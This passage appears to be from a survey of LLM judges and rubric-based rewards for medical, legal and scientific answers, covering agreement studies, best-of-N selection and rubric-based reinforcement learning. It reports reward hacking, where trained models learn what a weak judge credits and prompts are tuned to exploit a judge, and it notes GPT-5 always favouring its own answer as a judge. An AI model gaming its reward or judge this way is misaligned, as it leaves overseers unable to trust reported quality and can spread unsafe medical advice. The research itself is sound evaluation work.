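There still seems to be no equivalent test of scalar reward models against preferences from physicians, lawyers or scientists. Most such models did no better than chance on *RubricBench*, but it consists mainly of general chat and coding. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, though, as judges of paired answers about hospital patients, using pairs on which two clinicians had agreed. The clinicians were orthopaedic surgeons for spine cases and family physicians for obesity cases.

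| Judge | Spine: agreement | Obesity: agreement | Spine: kappa | Obesity: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78% | 85% | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 86% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 84% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55% | 78% | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 69% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

MedGemma agreed with the surgeons 78% of the time, but its kappa was slightly below zero. The surgeons preferred one model's answers in roughly nine out of ten comparisons, so a judge that always chose that model would have agreed with them even more often. GPT-5 came last in both specialties, and it always chose its own answer when that was one of the two.

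### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one question and a judge picks one. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's replies to a medical question averages 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The judge's errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10, so its scores correlate with true quality at 0.71. If both are normally distributed, the expected results are:

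| Number of replies | Judge's score for its pick | True quality of its pick | True quality of the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| 16 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 85.1 |

The judge's scores are right on average, but when it picks the best of 100 replies, it overrates its pick by about 18 points. A reply usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the judge's error happened to raise its score.

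Selection still improves the replies in this example, but it can do harm if the judge has a rare, serious blind spot. Suppose one reply in 50 contains a wrong dose, explained so convincingly that the judge gives it the top score. When choosing among four replies, the judge will pick a wrong dose about 8% of the time, and among 100 replies, about 87% of the time. The problem would barely show up in an ordinary agreement study, because it affects only 2% of replies.

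In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 everyday chatbot prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores that came with the data, which Landesberg treats as a proxy for true quality. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

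Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts led to poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 gave those answers low scores, which raised the overall correlation. This agreement doesn't help when choosing among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27.

Ties were another problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of comparisons. Landesberg gives an example of four answers with true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice between them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

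Comparing answers in pairs reduced the ties. On 7,000 pairs, it raised the share of the possible improvement captured from 21% to 61%, though some of these pairs were very easy. In smaller tests that compared every pair among four answers on a fixed computing budget, pairwise judging did worse than scoring. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 as the judge captured 69% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B captured 19%.

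Recalibrating the scores raised the overall correlation but hardly changed which answers were selected, because it mostly kept them in the same order. A hospital that wants a judge to choose between draft replies should therefore test it on several drafts for the same patient, not on a mixture of easy and hard cases.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. A judge that is equally harsh on every answer does no damage. But if it overrates answers with wrong doses, the model will write more of them, and an error that appeared in one reply in 50 can end up in one in five.

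Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to provide the score, or reward. When the judge checked the criteria separately, the formula was

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9 and are worded positively, so an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake.

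The weights in the sodium bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. A reply that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends the whole 780 milliequivalents at once, gets (1.0 + 0.7)/5.3 = 0.32. A short reply that recommends about 150 because faster correction is risky, without showing the calculation, gets (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5.3 = 0.49. The safe reply scores higher, but training would still favour the dangerous one over any reply that scored below 0.32.

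The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Training worked best when the judge gave one overall rating based on the whole rubric. Compared with training on simple ratings without a rubric, the relative improvement was up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Generic criteria did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

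A separate experiment trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

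Expert knowledge in either form helped, but the gap between the last two rows is too small to show that models write better rubrics than physicians. *ClinAlign* (2026) similarly found that, on 7,034 questions, rubrics built from general principles trained a model about as well as physicians' rubrics did.

Removing the pitfalls from the model-written rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls were not specific enough, because predicting a model's most serious mistakes often takes human expertise. A physician who has seen parents misuse ibuprofen may be better able than a model to write that criterion.

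GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results. Physicians wrote the test's criteria, but no physician checked the trained models' answers, so part of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini gives credit for. The science result is more convincing because multiple-choice questions have known answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reduces the overlap between training and testing by training on one set of criteria and testing on physicians' rubrics with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

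### Rubrics learned from another model's preferences

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to build a better reward model. A language model compares preferred and rejected answers and writes criteria that explain the difference. Some criteria are hard rules taken from the prompt, and others are broader principles. The method keeps a rubric only if a judge using it picks the originally preferred answer. The researchers then train one model to write rubrics and another to compare answers using those rubrics.

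The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 70.1% on a set of mostly chat and instruction-following tests, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier model of similar size. Unlike a scalar reward model, it produces criteria that a person can read and challenge.

Those criteria don't necessarily contain expert knowledge. For the medical and science questions, two general reward models had determined which answer was labeled better. If they rated a confident reply suggesting ibuprofen for a six-week-old baby higher, the filter would discard a rubric that penalized the suggestion, because it contradicted the recorded preference. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, the reference answer could correct that mistake.

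### Learning the judge instead of the task

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, tested GPT-4o-mini as a training judge in a follow-up study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same answers against the same rubrics.

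With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising while the three stronger judges' scores levelled off. The researchers counted how often all three stronger judges rejected the credit that the model had just started to earn on a criterion.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

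On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

Many of the judge's wrong credits went to answers that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires the calculation steps and then the lower, safer dose. If the judge overlooks the second part, the dangerous reply's reward rises from 0.32 to 0.45. Splitting such criteria could prevent some of these errors. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many.

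*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's and tracks whether the gap grows. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing gap suggests that the model is adapting to the training judge. This check can miss errors that both judges share.

A model can adapt to a judge even if its weights don't change. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite the instructions for answering Swiss law exam questions. The software revised them over six rounds, using feedback from either a strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, or a lenient one, Qwen3-32B. The table shows how much the new instructions raised scores on other questions, in points out of 100.

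| Model answering | Tuned to strict, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient, scored by strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +3.4 | +2.3 | +5.5 | +7.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.8 | +1.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +4.7 | +3.2 | +6.5 | +3.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.0 | +5.8 | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Prompts tuned to the strict judge always gained less with the lenient one. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the strict judge's feedback led to narrow rules about particular statutes and even to invented legal jargon. But the strict judge gave three of the four models higher scores with prompts tuned to the lenient judge than with prompts tuned to itself. The narrow rules therefore seem to have fitted the practice questions too closely, as well as the judge. Every prompt still improved on the original when the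 other judge scored it. No lawyer graded the answers, so the study can't show how much the legal analysis improved. Nagl, who worked on this study, concludes in the later survey that no rubric judge is yet robust to manipulation.

### Learning the rubric instead of the task

Even a perfect judge would not solve the whole problem, because a rubric lists only some of the qualities that make an answer good. Training rewards only those qualities, so the model can lose the others.

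Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this in the medical model trained with the better judge. With the rubric, the three stronger judges chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. Only 9% went to criteria that checked whether its claims were true or penalized unwanted content. Longer answers can meet more of the inclusion criteria, but they also give a model more chances to be wrong. HealthBench's physicians gave 22.5% of the weight to checking claims and penalizing unwanted content.

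The rubric-free verdicts may be wrong, since the general judges lacked the criteria that usually improve their grading. A physician might prefer the longer answer because it includes a warning that the shorter one omits. Only experts' verdicts on the two models' answers could settle this, and the study didn't collect any.

### Experts' verdicts on trained models

Few studies have asked experts to judge models trained this way. *ConRub-Med* (2026), for example, had two medical experts rate its criteria but tested the trained model only on benchmarks.

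In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. A copy of the original model graded the plans. Then 25 machine-learning experts compared plans that the original and trained models wrote for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. They rated these plans as more thorough and more likely to succeed, but preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time. The training judge did not detect this weakness. Its scores for cost and effort kept rising, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, fell. The researchers used the version from step 100, before the two judges' overall scores began to diverge at about step 120. They also limited plans to 750 words, which kept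 the model from satisfying more criteria just by writing more.

Nagar and colleagues trained *CLR-voyance*, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, on real hospital records. The model received a patient's record up to a certain point and answered a question about diagnosis or care. Another model, which also received the record of what the care team did next, wrote the rubric. On rubrics of this kind, the trained model scored 84.9% and GPT-5 scored 77.8%.

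Four physicians compared the answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model.

| Compared with | Orthopaedic surgeons, spine cases | Family physicians, obesity cases |
|---|---|---|
| Its original model | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

Both the surgeons and the family physicians preferred the trained model to the original, so the training did more than raise the judge's scores. But the trained model's lead over GPT-5 disappeared among the family physicians. Its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons valued thoroughness because missing something could be negligent, while the family physicians wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. A rubric that rewards exhaustive answers therefore suits the surgeons better.

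The physicians also found that the model sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient was already taking, which could lead to dangerous interactions, particularly with opioids. Nagar and colleagues propose adding a drug-interaction check to the rubrics.
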